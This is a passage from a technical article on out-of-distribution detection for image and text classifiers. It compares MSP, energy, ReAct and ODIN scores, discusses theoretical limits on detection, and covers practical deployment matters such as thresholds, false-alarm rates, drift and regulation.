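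Before each new task, the images from earlier tasks served as ID and those from the new task as OOD. The datasets were CUB-200, which covers 200 bird species, and ImageNet-R, which also has 200 classes. The table gives AUROC at the end of training, averaged over three random orders of the classes:

| Dataset and final layer | Score | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200, linear | MSP | 79.3% | 77.4% | 79.6% |
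| CUB-200, linear | Energy | 83.8% | 79.9% | 73.4% |
| ImageNet-R, linear | MSP | 85.4% | 86.3% | 85.3% |
| ImageNet-R, linear | Energy | 87.3% | 86.4% | 82.1% |
| ImageNet-R, KAN | MSP | 84.8% | 85.6% | 85.4% |
| ImageNet-R, KAN | Energy | 87.5% | 87.7% | 86.9% |

With an ordinary linear layer, the energy score does better than MSP when there are five tasks but worse when there are 20. The change is largest on the bird species, where the energy score is 4.5 points ahead with five tasks and 6.1 points behind with 20.

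A likely reason is that the logits of classes from different tasks end up on different scales, because the network never learns those classes together. Suppose an image of an old class has logits of (6, 0, 0), and a novel image that resembles some recent classes has logits of (0, 8, 7). The energy score is 6.0 for the old class and 8.3 for the novel image, so it ranks them in the wrong order. MSP ranks them correctly, at 0.995 and 0.73, because it depends only on the differences between logits.

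The final layer also affects how the scores compare. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) layer passes each feature through several bump-shaped functions before weighting the results, so learning a new class mostly changes the weights for the feature values its images produce. With this layer, the energy score kept its lead on ImageNet-R at 20 tasks but still fell behind MSP on the bird species, 78.3% to 81.9%.

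Each column of the table is a separate experiment that divides the same 200 classes differently, so the columns don't show one classifier's progress as it learns. The final test also becomes less balanced as the number of tasks grows, from 160 known and 40 novel classes with five tasks to 190 and 10 with 20 tasks. This change may partly explain the reversal. Entropy, which also ignores any shift common to all the logits, beat MSP in all six experiments with the linear layer and beat the energy score in the four with 10 or 20 tasks. The comparison did not include ODIN or ReAct.

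### Which score to choose

MSP is the better choice when a system should reject the classifier's errors as well as novel inputs, particularly if errors are common. It is also safer for a transformer, or a network trained with label smoothing or blended images, when the developer has no suitable OOD images for comparing detectors. On near-OOD images, the other three scores rarely improve detection enough to outweigh these advantages. Fitting a temperature can add a small gain with almost no extra work.

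The energy score suits a convolutional network with standard training if the expected novel inputs look quite different from the known classes and the developer has no data for tuning. Maximum logit takes equally little compute and did about as well in the OpenOOD tests, so there is little reason to prefer either. Neither is a good choice if the classifier will learn many groups of classes one after another, unless tests on that classifier show that its logits remain comparable.

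The case for using ReAct is strongest on a ResNet with standard training, many classes and no negative penultimate activations, the kind of network Sun and colleagues designed it for. If the novel inputs are also far-OOD, ReAct can remove more than half of MSP's ranking errors. A developer who later retrains the ResNet with a newer recipe should test ReAct again, because the new recipe may improve accuracy but make detection much worse.

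ODIN is harder to recommend. On the full ImageNet, it matched the energy score on far-OOD images, did worse on near-OOD ones, and took two or three times as long to run. It is most clearly worth using when a developer needs to flag changes in style as well as new classes, since Hsu and colleagues found that it detected sketches and quick drawings of known objects much better than MSP. The developer would still need some examples of the expected changes to check that the extra passes help.

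## Whether a classifier's outputs can reveal an unfamiliar input

All four scores accept input E in the five-input example, so switching between them does not help with inputs of that kind. In a 2025 position paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference, Li and colleagues argue that such errors are unavoidable for any detector that relies on the logits or features of a classifier trained only on known classes. The classifier learns what separates those classes from one another, but it is not trained to learn what separates them from everything else. The argument applies to most of the detectors described so far.

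MSP and other logit scores measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label fits an input. The Mahalanobis distance and other feature scores measure how far the input's activations are from those of the training images. Both are related to whether the input comes from a different distribution, but neither measures this directly. For example, a classifier may be unsure how to label a familiar photograph because it shows two known objects, yet give a new object a confident label.

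### Different images with the same activations

Because inputs A and E have the same activations, a detector that uses only those activations must either accept both or flag both.

Suppose a tenth of the novel inputs produce activations distributed exactly like those of familiar inputs, and an ideal detector separates the rest perfectly. Its AUROC is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50%, or 95%. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs also accepts 95% of these inputs and none of the other novel ones, so FPR95 is 0.1 × 95%, or 9.5%. No other score computed from the same activations can improve on these figures.

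Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), and it reached 95% accuracy on them. When they tested it on dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 53.7%. The network could tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning anything that distinguishes cats from dogs. In another small network, trained on cars and trucks, the confidence scores for dogs were nearly identical to those for trucks.

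The failure is easy to produce in networks with two or three classes. A network trained on ImageNet's thousand classes, which include many breeds of dog, has to learn much finer distinctions. To measure how much overlap remains in such networks, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, to separate the features of ImageNet images from those of OOD images, and measured its AUROC on held-out images. A real detector has no labelled OOD images, so they treat the oracle's AUROC as the best that any feature score could achieve, and the gap between it and 100% as irreducible error.

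On ImageNet-OOD, the hand-picked set of new classes, the oracle made errors with every network. The error shrank slowly as networks and their training sets grew, and was still over 5% for the largest of the 12 networks, the ViT-G/14 version of DINOv2. By the calculation above, a 5% error would result if about a tenth of the OOD images were indistinguishable from familiar ones.

"Irreducible" is too strong for this error. The oracle can only draw a flat boundary through the feature space, and a detector with a curved boundary, such as KNN, might separate some images that the oracle can't. The oracle also uses only the penultimate features, and two images with the same penultimate features may differ in earlier layers, which GRAM uses directly and which affect ODIN's gradients.

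Overlap was not the only source of error, since real detectors did considerably worse than the oracle, even on DINOv2. Li and colleagues could close much of the gap by using the OOD images to choose the directions in which to measure the Mahalanobis distance. The features contained useful information in those cases, but ID data alone wasn't enough to identify which directions mattered.

### Uncertainty about the label

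Any overlap between the features of in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs also affects the logits. Li and colleagues distinguish label uncertainty (doubt about which known label is correct) from OOD uncertainty (doubt about whether the input is ID). Logit scores have the further weakness of using label uncertainty as a substitute for OOD uncertainty.

To show the difference, they used human annotations to find ImageNet images that fit more than one of its labels. These images are in-distribution because they come from the same source as the training data. Five networks, including DINOv2, classified them with much less certainty than other ImageNet images, and the AUROC for separating them from ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%. MSP makes the same mistake when it flags a familiar image with input D's logits.

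A classifier can also make the opposite mistake and be confident about a new object. Li and colleagues report that logit scores did no better than chance on the "striped" class of Textures. This example is weaker than it looks, because Bitterwolf and colleagues had found that some of those pictures show zebras, which are an ImageNet class, so a network may be right to be confident about them.

A broader test covered 14 networks and three OOD sets: ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist. The average FPR95 was 66.5% for MSP and over 60% for maximum logit, entropy and the energy score. The comparison did not include ReAct or similar methods, which do much better than these four scores on some far-OOD images.

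The researchers found similar failures in text. They tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs based on image captions, FPR95 was 95% to 96%, no better than chance. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so this is covariate shift. Accepting a pair that BART labels correctly does no harm. QNLI, which is based on questions and answers, is a clearer change of task. For this dataset, the paper reports an FPR95 of 83% to 88% in its table but above 92% in its text.

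### Ensembles and epistemic uncertainty

Some researchers try to avoid confusing ambiguity with novelty by dividing uncertainty into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, as when an image fits two labels. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not having enough data to know which model is right, and it should be higher for inputs unlike the training data. A common way to estimate it is a deep ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same task. If p stands for one network's class probabilities and H for entropy, then

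H(average p) = average H(p) + I.

The average H(p) is the aleatoric part. The epistemic part, I, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of network, and it measures how much the networks' predictions differ.

Suppose two networks both give probabilities of (0.5, 0.5). The total entropy is 0.693, all of it aleatoric. If one network instead gives (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), the average prediction and total entropy stay the same, but each network's own entropy is only 0.325, so the epistemic part is 0.368. The epistemic part can therefore distinguish an ambiguous image from one on which the networks disagree, even when the average predictions are identical.

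Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as ID data grows. With unlimited ID data, they argue, the model's parameters would be known exactly and epistemic uncertainty would disappear, but novel inputs would still exist. They tested this with a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks that used fixed features from a ResNet-18. They estimated a probability distribution over the final-layer weights instead of a single set of weights. As they added training images, this distribution narrowed and detection got worse, until it was about as poor as with a single set of weights.

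The experiment used a linear layer on fixed features, and enough data can determine that layer's weights. A full network is more flexible, so many settings of its weights may agree on every familiar image but disagree on new ones, and more ID data would not remove that disagreement. Separately trained networks may also learn different features, so a new image that matches a familiar one in one network, as E matches A, may not match it in another. The argument shows that epistemic uncertainty differs from novelty, but not that ensembles must fail when data is plentiful.

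In practice, however, epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty have been hard to tell apart. Jaeger and colleagues estimated both with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times while randomly switching off some of its units. The epistemic measure should have been better at detecting new classes, but they found no such pattern. On wildlife photographs with 40% of the classes withheld, the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all thresholds, was 21.8% with the epistemic measure and 17.5% with the aleatoric one. Monte Carlo dropout is an approximation, so a better estimate might give a different result.

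### What learning theory rules out

Li and colleagues mainly consider classifiers trained in the usual way. Fang and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether any algorithm could learn to detect OOD inputs from ID data alone.

If α is the share of OOD inputs, the overall error is

R = (1 − α)R_in + αR_out,

where R_in is the error rate on ID inputs and R_out is the error rate on OOD inputs. The algorithm must cope with a whole collection of possible ID and OOD distributions. Detection is learnable if, as the training set grows, the algorithm's error approaches the lowest error that any of its available rules could achieve, for every case in the collection.

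With no restriction on the OOD data, this is impossible for any non-trivial set of rules, because ID and OOD inputs may overlap. Suppose there are three types of input. ID inputs are half type a and half type b, and OOD inputs are half type b and half type c. Even a detector that handles a and c perfectly has to decide what to do with b:

| Share of OOD inputs | Error if it accepts b | Error if it flags b |
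|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 45% |
| 90% | 45% | 5% |

The training data contains no OOD inputs and gives no information about how common they will be, so no algorithm can make the right choice in both cases. Inputs A and E overlap in this way for any detector that receives only their activations.

Detection can be impossible to learn even when ID and OOD inputs do not overlap. A useful detector must accept some inputs it has never seen, or it would reject nearly every new photograph of a known object. Without further assumptions, OOD inputs could fall among the unseen inputs it accepts. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is then unlearnable under conditions that neural networks usually meet. One is a finite VC dimension, which limits how many ways the available rules can divide up a set of inputs. In ordinary supervised learning, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees that learning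 is possible.

Fang and colleagues show that, for fully connected networks combined with MSP, temperature scaling or the energy score, detection when in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs don't overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. If it is finite, a large enough network is sufficient. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are about 10^7,398 possible CIFAR images, so the guarantee has little practical value. Fang and colleagues present the result as theoretical support for these scores, but it concerns what a network could learn under a suitable algorithm, and ordinary classifier training may not be one.

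Stronger assumptions make detection learnable. One is a minimum distance between ID and OOD inputs, which Fang and colleagues use to define far-OOD. If the input space is also closed and bounded, a KNN detector can succeed given enough data. Detection is also learnable if the density has upper and lower limits wherever inputs occur and some available rule makes no errors. Near-OOD inputs may overlap with ID ones, so detecting them may be impossible in some cases, a question Fang and colleagues leave open. They conclude that no single algorithm will work everywhere. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, later proved similar impossibility results for AUROC.

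Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, tried to explain why detectors work better in practice than these theorems suggest. They relaxed the definition of learnability so that the amount of training data needed can depend on the distributions. Even then, detection is not always learnable when the ID and OOD distributions don't overlap, which disproves a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. But it is learnable if ID and OOD inputs are always more than a known distance τ apart. The detector accepts inputs within τ of a training example and flags all others. It never accepts an OOD input, and it mistakenly flags fewer ID inputs as training examples fill the ID region. Detection is also learnable without a minimum distance if the distributions don't overlap and either the ID or the OOD density is sufficiently smooth.

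These results fit the benchmarks, where detectors do much better on far-OOD images than on near-OOD ones. But far-OOD images are easier to detect only if they are far away in the space where the detector measures distance. Photographs of different objects always differ in their pixels, but the distance between their features can be zero, as it is for A and E.

### Information that detectors cannot find

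*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) distinguishes between whether a network retains the necessary information and whether a detector can find it. The paper studies a detector that switches off parts of a transformer and measures how the features change. On a set of scanned documents, the detector's AUROC was 32.6%, far below chance, because the network and the detector had both trained on memos, which were supposed to be OOD. Removing memos from the training data raised the AUROC to 91.1%.

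Some apparent limits of detection may therefore come from mistakes in how a test was built. Such mistakes probably don't explain the results of Li and colleagues, who used separate OOD datasets or classes left out of training. Balachandran also developed a check for the flaw and applied it to 24 standard pairings of networks and datasets. The check flagged only one, with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, and Balachandran attributes that result to the difficulty of the task.

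The corrected tests also support Li and colleagues by showing that the detectors' measurements contained most of the information needed to identify OOD inputs, but that ID data alone did not reveal how to use it. In 19 settings, a linear classifier trained on these measurements with OOD labels reached an AUROC of 87% to 100%. Detectors without OOD labels did worse. In the hardest case, newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the linear classifier reached 88.2% and the detectors only 51% to 60%. Density models have the same limitation. Outlier exposure overcomes it only for OOD inputs like its training examples, and somewhat reduces accuracy on altered images.

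SigLIP2 showed a similar gap on Fi-ImageNet-1k, where detection improved sharply when it was given the correct names. With DINOv3-7B, the best detector that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested beat the second-best by only 2.8 points and still accepted most of the new objects. Choosing a different score evidently can't make up for missing information about which differences matter.

Broader pretraining helps more. In tests by Li and colleagues, the FPR95 of maximum logit on ImageNet-OOD was 80.4% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 44.8% for the largest DINOv2 network, and on Textures it was 54.4% and 34.4%. They accept that pretraining on many classes is useful because it leads a network to learn more features. However, AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose sharply for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of its images, while accuracy hardly changed. Part of the benefit therefore comes from having already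 seen the "new" classes.

Detectors also appear to respond to more than label uncertainty. Krumpl and colleagues asked whether they merely identify images that the classifier is likely to get wrong. Performance at separating OOD images from correctly classified ID images correlated strongly with performance at separating them from misclassified ones (rank correlation 0.87). GRAM can also detect OOD images without detecting errors. Together, these findings count against treating every detector as a measure of the classifier's uncertainty. They do not answer the objection to feature scores, since GRAM still measures how unusual an image's features are.

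### Detecting wrong answers instead of new inputs

Guérin et al. and Jaeger et al. would change the goal to catching wrong predictions. This removes part of the objection to logit scores, because label uncertainty is a sensible thing to measure when looking for likely mistakes. But the new goal does not help with E, because the classifier has the same activations for E and A and gets only A right.

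The choice of goal changes which score does best. Jaeger and colleagues compared MSP with the Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. The figures are error rates among accepted images, averaged over all thresholds, and accepting an image from a new class always counts as an error:

| Test images | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Artificially damaged images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
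| Unseen varieties of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

For the unseen varieties, the network learned broad groups of classes with one class left out of each. MSP did better on all three kinds of image for which a correct label was available, while the Mahalanobis distance did better on two of the three sets of new classes. Across all their datasets, Jaeger and colleagues found no method that consistently beat softmax scores on the full range of failures, so a system that mostly encounters poor-quality images of known objects would gain little from a dedicated OOD score.

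Li, Sha and colleagues tested pairs of scores on both goals combined. Adding an OOD score to MSP helped considerably on far-OOD images but only slightly on near-OOD ones.

In research on vision-based aircraft landing, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) also follows Guérin and colleagues in favouring monitors that anticipate a model's errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific check, in which researchers first identify the internal features that the network relies on and the system then discards any prediction made without them. This could catch an image that looks normal and produces a confident output for the wrong reasons. But if the check uses the same activations as the detectors in the five-input example, E will pass, because it has every feature that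 A has.

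## Using a detector in a deployed system

Every detector misses some novel inputs and flags some familiar ones. Its usefulness in a deployed system depends on the score, but just as much on how often novel inputs arrive and what the system does with the inputs it flags.

### From an image to an action

*A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that systems that screen photographs of the retina for disease can receive the wrong images by mistake, including photographs of the outside of the eye and even chest X-rays. A monitor in a screening clinic could handle a photograph of the outer eye as follows.

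1. It checks the file's metadata against simple rules, such as a list of approved cameras. The photograph passes, because the staff took it with the usual camera.
2. The classifier processes the photograph, and the monitor computes a score from its outputs.
3. The monitor compares the score with a threshold that the developers set before launch.
4. If the score reaches the threshold, the clinic uses the classifier's label. If not, the system withholds the label and does something else.

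The simplest alternative is to abstain and ask for another photograph. The system can also hand the case to a person. In *ARMADA* (2025), several robots share a pool of human operators, and an idle operator takes over any robot that the detector flags as having failed.

A moving machine often can't wait for a person, so it needs a safe action it can take by itself. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025), the robot responds to an alarm by replacing its original plan with a safer one. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), Aslam, Habib and colleagues tested an emergency stop on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a parking lot. Their monitor flagged a person lying on the road, a posture missing from the training data, and the car stopped. Stopping is a reasonable fallback in a parking lot but is riskier on a motorway. The design also includes a switch to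 simpler software that finds objects by their geometry, but they did not test this.

### Setting the threshold

Developers usually set the threshold using familiar images held out from training. They score these images and pick the value that 95% of them reach. A network tends to be more confident about images it was trained on, so a threshold set on training images would be too high, and the system would flag too many new images of familiar things.

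A larger held-out set also makes the false-alarm rate more predictable. If the threshold is the k-th lowest of n held-out scores, a new familiar input falls below it with probability k/(n + 1) on average. With n = 1,000 and k = 50, this average is 5.0%, and the rate for a particular held-out set typically differs from it by about 0.7 percentage points. With n = 100 and k = 5, the typical difference is 2.1 points. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) used 50 normal runs to set the threshold for each simulated task, but only 10 for a task on a real robot. With ten runs, even a threshold at the most unusual score would flag one new normal run in eleven on average.

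A detector's false-alarm rate can be correct overall but differ between groups. Kim, Tadesse and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology Using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning*, found that detectors flagged OOD skin images more readily when the skin was dark, probably because the training data contained few such images. If detectors also flag familiar conditions more readily on dark skin, the system will withhold more diagnoses from patients with darker skin. Developers can check this by measuring the false-alarm rate for each group.

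### How many alarms are real

Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive, 100 of them are novel, and the threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones. The table uses the average FPR95 that Sun and colleagues reported for MSP and ReAct on their ImageNet ResNet-50, and adds an ideal detector for comparison.

| | MSP (FPR95 66.95%) | ReAct (FPR95 31.43%) | Ideal detector (FPR95 0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel inputs caught | 33 | 69 | 100 |
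| Novel inputs missed | 67 | 31 | 0 |
| False alarms | 495 | 495 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1 in 16 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 6 |

All three detectors raise 495 false alarms, because the threshold rejects 5% of the 9,900 familiar inputs however good the score is. The ideal detector could avoid them with a lower threshold, but the other two would then miss more novel inputs.

The share of alarms that are real also depends heavily on how common novel inputs are. If 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs were novel, about three in five of ReAct's alarms would be real. If only 10 were novel, about one in 74 would be. FPR95 and AUROC are the same in all these cases, so an operator can't estimate this share from either metric alone.

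If a person needs three minutes to check an alarm, checking all of ReAct's alarms takes 28 hours and checking all of MSP's takes 26. Reviewers find twice as many novel inputs with ReAct, so each one they find takes about 25 minutes of checking instead of 48. Novel inputs make up 1% of all inputs, and they still make up 0.3% of the inputs ReAct accepts and 0.7% of those MSP accepts. Reviewers who find fifteen false alarms for every real one may also stop checking carefully.

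False alarms are a worse problem for video. If a camera takes ten pictures a second, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate would raise 1,800 false alarms an hour. A vehicle therefore needs a much lower threshold, or a rule that it reacts only when the detector flags several pictures in a row.

Diagnostic software has the same difficulty with rare diseases. In *Evaluation of AI-Powered Routine Screening of Clinically Acquired cMRIs*, an aneurysm-detection program flagged 17.8% of 907 brain scans, but expert readers put the share with aneurysms at 2.3% to 6.5%. The readers judged about two-thirds of the program's findings irrelevant.

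### Weighing the two kinds of error

Accepting 95% of familiar inputs is a research convention, and a deployed system can use any other value. Let a missed novel input cost c_m and a false alarm cost c_f. Flagging an input lowers the expected cost if

P(novel | score) > c_f / (c_f + c_m).

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should flag any input with more than about a 5% chance of being novel. Developers rarely know this probability before launch, because it depends on what novel inputs will arrive and how often.

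They can still compare thresholds. Accepting 99% of familiar inputs instead of 95% would cut the false alarms in the example from 495 to 99. Suppose it also cut the number of novel inputs caught from 69 to 40. The system would then avoid 396 false alarms and miss 29 more novel inputs, so the change would be worthwhile only if a miss did less harm than about 14 false alarms.

Falling back on specialists can slow the work. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe software at the Mayo Clinic that outlines arteries in the head and neck. When it failed, specialists drew the outlines from scratch, and the median turnaround rose from 19 to 44 minutes. The choice of setting also depends on how many reviewers are available. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* suggests that a busy screening programme with few specialists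 may prefer a setting that catches fewer cases but sends fewer images for review.

A cautious monitor can reject many inputs that the network handles correctly. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a network that locates runways for aircraft landing made mistakes on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic images. One monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle, another checked simple image properties such as brightness, and a third checked the network's logits. Together they caught 48% of the mistakes, but they also rejected correctly handled images that made up 31.1% of the full set.

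The classifier still made mistakes on 17.7% of the remaining images, only a slightly lower rate than before. With the logit monitor alone, it made mistakes on 18.1% of the accepted images, and the monitor wrongly rejected only 6.6% of all images. The other two monitors contributed mainly by rejecting more images of every kind. The paper concludes that the monitors leave too few usable predictions for a safety-critical system.

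### What changes after launch

A threshold set before launch stays correct only while familiar inputs keep looking the same. A new camera or a change of season can lower the scores of familiar objects, which raises false alarms even without novel inputs. In the runway tests, heavy artificial fog raised the image-property monitor's wrongful rejections from 15.0% of all images in clear conditions to 66.6%, although the network still handled 70.7% of the foggy images correctly. The logit monitor's wrongful rejections rose only from 6.6% to 9.0%, but it caught only slightly more than a quarter of the network's mistakes in fog.

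Retraining also changes the scores. Suppose it makes every logit in the invented network 1.2 times as large, which leaves the predictions unchanged. The energy score of the novel input C rises from 6.0 to 7.2, so a threshold of 7 set before retraining now accepts it. Developers therefore have to set the threshold and test the detector again after each retraining.

Flagged inputs are useful for retraining. Sergin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels*, recommend logging new kinds of fault so people can examine them and update the model. Their tests used images of hot-rolled steel. Aslam and colleagues retrained their system on the recording of the person lying on the road. When they repeated the test, the monitor no longer flagged the scene and the car did not make an emergency stop. The second test used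 the same scene as the retraining, so it is weak evidence that the system would recognise someone lying on a different road.

Detecting gradual change, or drift, in a stream of inputs is a different task from judging one input. Suppose scores for familiar images have a standard deviation of 1, and a new camera lowers them all by 0.3. A detector that judges images one at a time barely separates old images from new ones, with an AUROC of 58%. But the average scores of 200 old and 200 new images would differ by three standard errors, which is clear evidence of a change. A single novel image among 10,000, however, hardly affects the average.

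Drift does not always make a classifier less accurate. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, altered the features of two chest X-ray classifiers only in directions that the final layer ignores, so every output stayed the same. A drift monitor based on the features raised an alarm in all six tests, while one based on the logits raised none. When they altered the images, for example by blurring them, the feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of tests and the logit monitor in 52%.

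Neither monitor reliably indicated harm. Changes in the average output probabilities best predicted how much less accurate those probabilities became, while a feature-based measure best predicted how much worse the classifiers became at ranking patients by risk. Both classifiers had also fallen short of the study's minimum performance, so the results are better evidence of what the monitors measure than of how they would work in a hospital. An operator who gets a drift alarm still needs some freshly labelled images to check whether the classifier has become worse.

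### When benchmark results do not carry over

Some detectors go into applications after very small tests. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy for a detector tested on 50 brain scans and 50 other images. The other images were easy cases, such as photographs and X-rays. The single error fell in one of these groups of 50, and one error in 50 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 11% for that group.

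Detectors can perform close to chance on data other than everyday photographs. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested 15 detectors on networks that predict properties of materials, such as refractive index, from the arrangement of atoms. It withheld one group of materials at a time, such as carbides, and treated that group as OOD. Over 264 combinations of network, property and withheld group, every detector's median AUROC was within 0.01 of chance (0.5), and the best average was 0.531.

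The tests did not include MSP, ODIN or the energy score because these networks output a single number and so have no class probabilities or logits. ReAct's clipping followed by a Mahalanobis distance averaged 51.2%.

To find out why the detectors failed, Yu and colleagues trained a classifier on the same features, with each material labelled as OOD or not. For three of the five properties, even this classifier did no better than chance, so the features appear to have lost the relevant information. For the other two, it averaged about 60%, compared with about 52% for the detectors.

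The choice of OOD groups may also partly explain the poor results. The networks made larger errors on the withheld materials in only 153 of the 264 combinations. In the other 111, a successful detector would have flagged predictions that were no worse than usual. Among the 153, the detectors tended to do better when the errors were larger.

The best detector can also change from one kind of image to another. Wisell and Sekeh (2026), in *SABRE*, tested nine detectors on the features of one CLIP model. For photographs, the known classes were 100 of ImageNet's and the OOD images came from iNaturalist. For microscope images of bowel tissue, five tissue types were known and three were novel. These are some of the AUROCs:

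| Detector | Photographs | Tissue |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 87.9% | 29.9% |
| Energy score | 98.5% | 43.6% |
| Maximum concept matching | 97.7% | 31.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 93.1% | 79.6% |

The energy score performed best of the four methods on photographs but did worse than chance on tissue. Maximum softmax probability ranked novel tissue as more familiar than known tissue in about 70% of pairs.

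Wisell and Sekeh propose choosing detectors after deployment. They measure each detector's AUROC, A, on a small labelled sample from the new setting and give the detector a weight of max(0, 2A − 1). A detector with an AUROC of 80% gets a weight of 0.6, and one at or below chance gets zero. Language-model agents then pick up to three detectors for each image, and the system takes a weighted average of their scores.

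This reached an AUROC of 76.3% on tissue, but picking detectors at random with the same weights reached 76.6%, so the benefit came from the labelled sample and not from the agents' choices. The best single detector reached 79.9%, so a developer with such a sample could use whichever detector does best on it. Fifty labelled images were enough to rule out the four detectors that did worse than chance. But the novel images in the sample came from the same three tissue types as those in the test, so the result does not show that the chosen detectors would catch other kinds of novel images.

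Deliberately manipulated inputs can also defeat a detector that relies on a single score, as Gursoy and Mansard found.

### Two field studies

The Mayo Clinic runs 17 of its own imaging algorithms more than 10,000 times a week. Cook and colleagues describe a monitoring system based mainly on scan metadata, run counts and reports from staff. It sends an alert when a new scanner model appears or a setting falls outside its earlier range, and people also review the results. In radiology more widely, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, monitoring is often manual and starts only after someone notices a problem.

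The detectors in the earlier sections would all have missed one of the failures at the clinic. Someone had changed the text description attached to the scans, so the routing software no longer recognised them and sent no images to an algorithm that maps nerve fibres in the brain. A detector would have had nothing to score. The problem was found because the weekly count of the algorithm's runs fell to zero.

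*RAPT* (2026) reports a more direct test of a detector, on the Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The detector caught 56 of 63 abnormal runs and raised one false alarm in 15 normal ones. It also revealed set-up mistakes, such as badly tuned wrist motors. Failures often showed up in only a few of the robot's measurements, so thresholds for individual measurements were important alongside any overall score.

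With one false alarm in 15 normal runs, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 32%. The test also contained four times as many abnormal runs as normal ones. If only 1% of runs were abnormal and the measured rates held, about one alarm in eight would be real, the same as for ReAct in the earlier example.

### Regulation and standards

The European aviation regulator, EASA, defines a system's operational design domain as the conditions the system is meant for, including limits on surroundings, location and time of day. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* quotes this definition from EASA's 2024 guidance and adds that the regulator stresses the need to monitor for OOD inputs.

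Checking the domain does not replace an OOD detector, because an aircraft can be in the right place, in clear weather, above a runway unlike any in the training data. The training data may not match the domain either. In the runway study, only 64% of the original training images met the conditions the researchers specified.

For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed, including in unforeseen situations. Aslam and colleagues object that both standards presuppose complete, well-defined requirements, which developers can't write for a network that learns from examples. For instance, they can't specify pixel by pixel what a pedestrian looks like.

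*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* reports that US Food and Drug Administration guidance covers the whole life of a medical AI product, not just testing before release. The paper adds that there is little guidance on how to warn a doctor when a model is unsure about a particular case.

Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, these systems will have to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their surroundings, and the people overseeing them will have to be able to detect anomalies and unexpected performance. The Act does not prescribe a detector or a maximum error rate, so developers have to justify their choice of both.

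### Language models

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, its final layer outputs one logit for every token in the vocabulary. Anyone with access to the logits can compute MSP and the energy score for each generated token, but applying ReAct also requires the activations. ODIN is harder to apply because text has no pixel values to adjust slightly, though it could adjust the vectors that represent the tokens instead.

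These scores are less informative for generated text than for a class label. MSP is low whenever several words are equally suitable. If a model gives "good", "great" and "excellent" 30% each as the next word of a film review, MSP is 0.30, although 90% of the probability is on words with similar meanings. A model can also assign high probability to every word when it continues a false statement.

Multiplying token probabilities to score a whole answer makes long answers look unfamiliar. If every token has a probability of 0.95, the product is 0.60 for 10 tokens and 0.006 for 100. Averaging the log probabilities removes the effect of length but can hide a serious mistake. For an answer with 99 tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.05, the average corresponds to 0.96 per token, even if the doubtful token is the dose of a drug. One alternative is to generate several answers, group them by meaning and measure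 how much the answers disagree.

It is also unclear what the detector should flag when there is no list of classes. A model trained on much of the web has training data on most subjects, and it can answer wrongly on a familiar subject or correctly on an unusual one. Detecting wrong answers is usually more useful, and this is closer to misclassification detection than to OOD detection.

The four scores apply most directly when a language model assigns text to fixed categories, such as types of customer message. The threshold and base-rate calculations are then the same as for images, and so are the weaknesses. In the 2016 text experiments, for example, MSP was much worse at detecting withheld newsgroup topics than product reviews.
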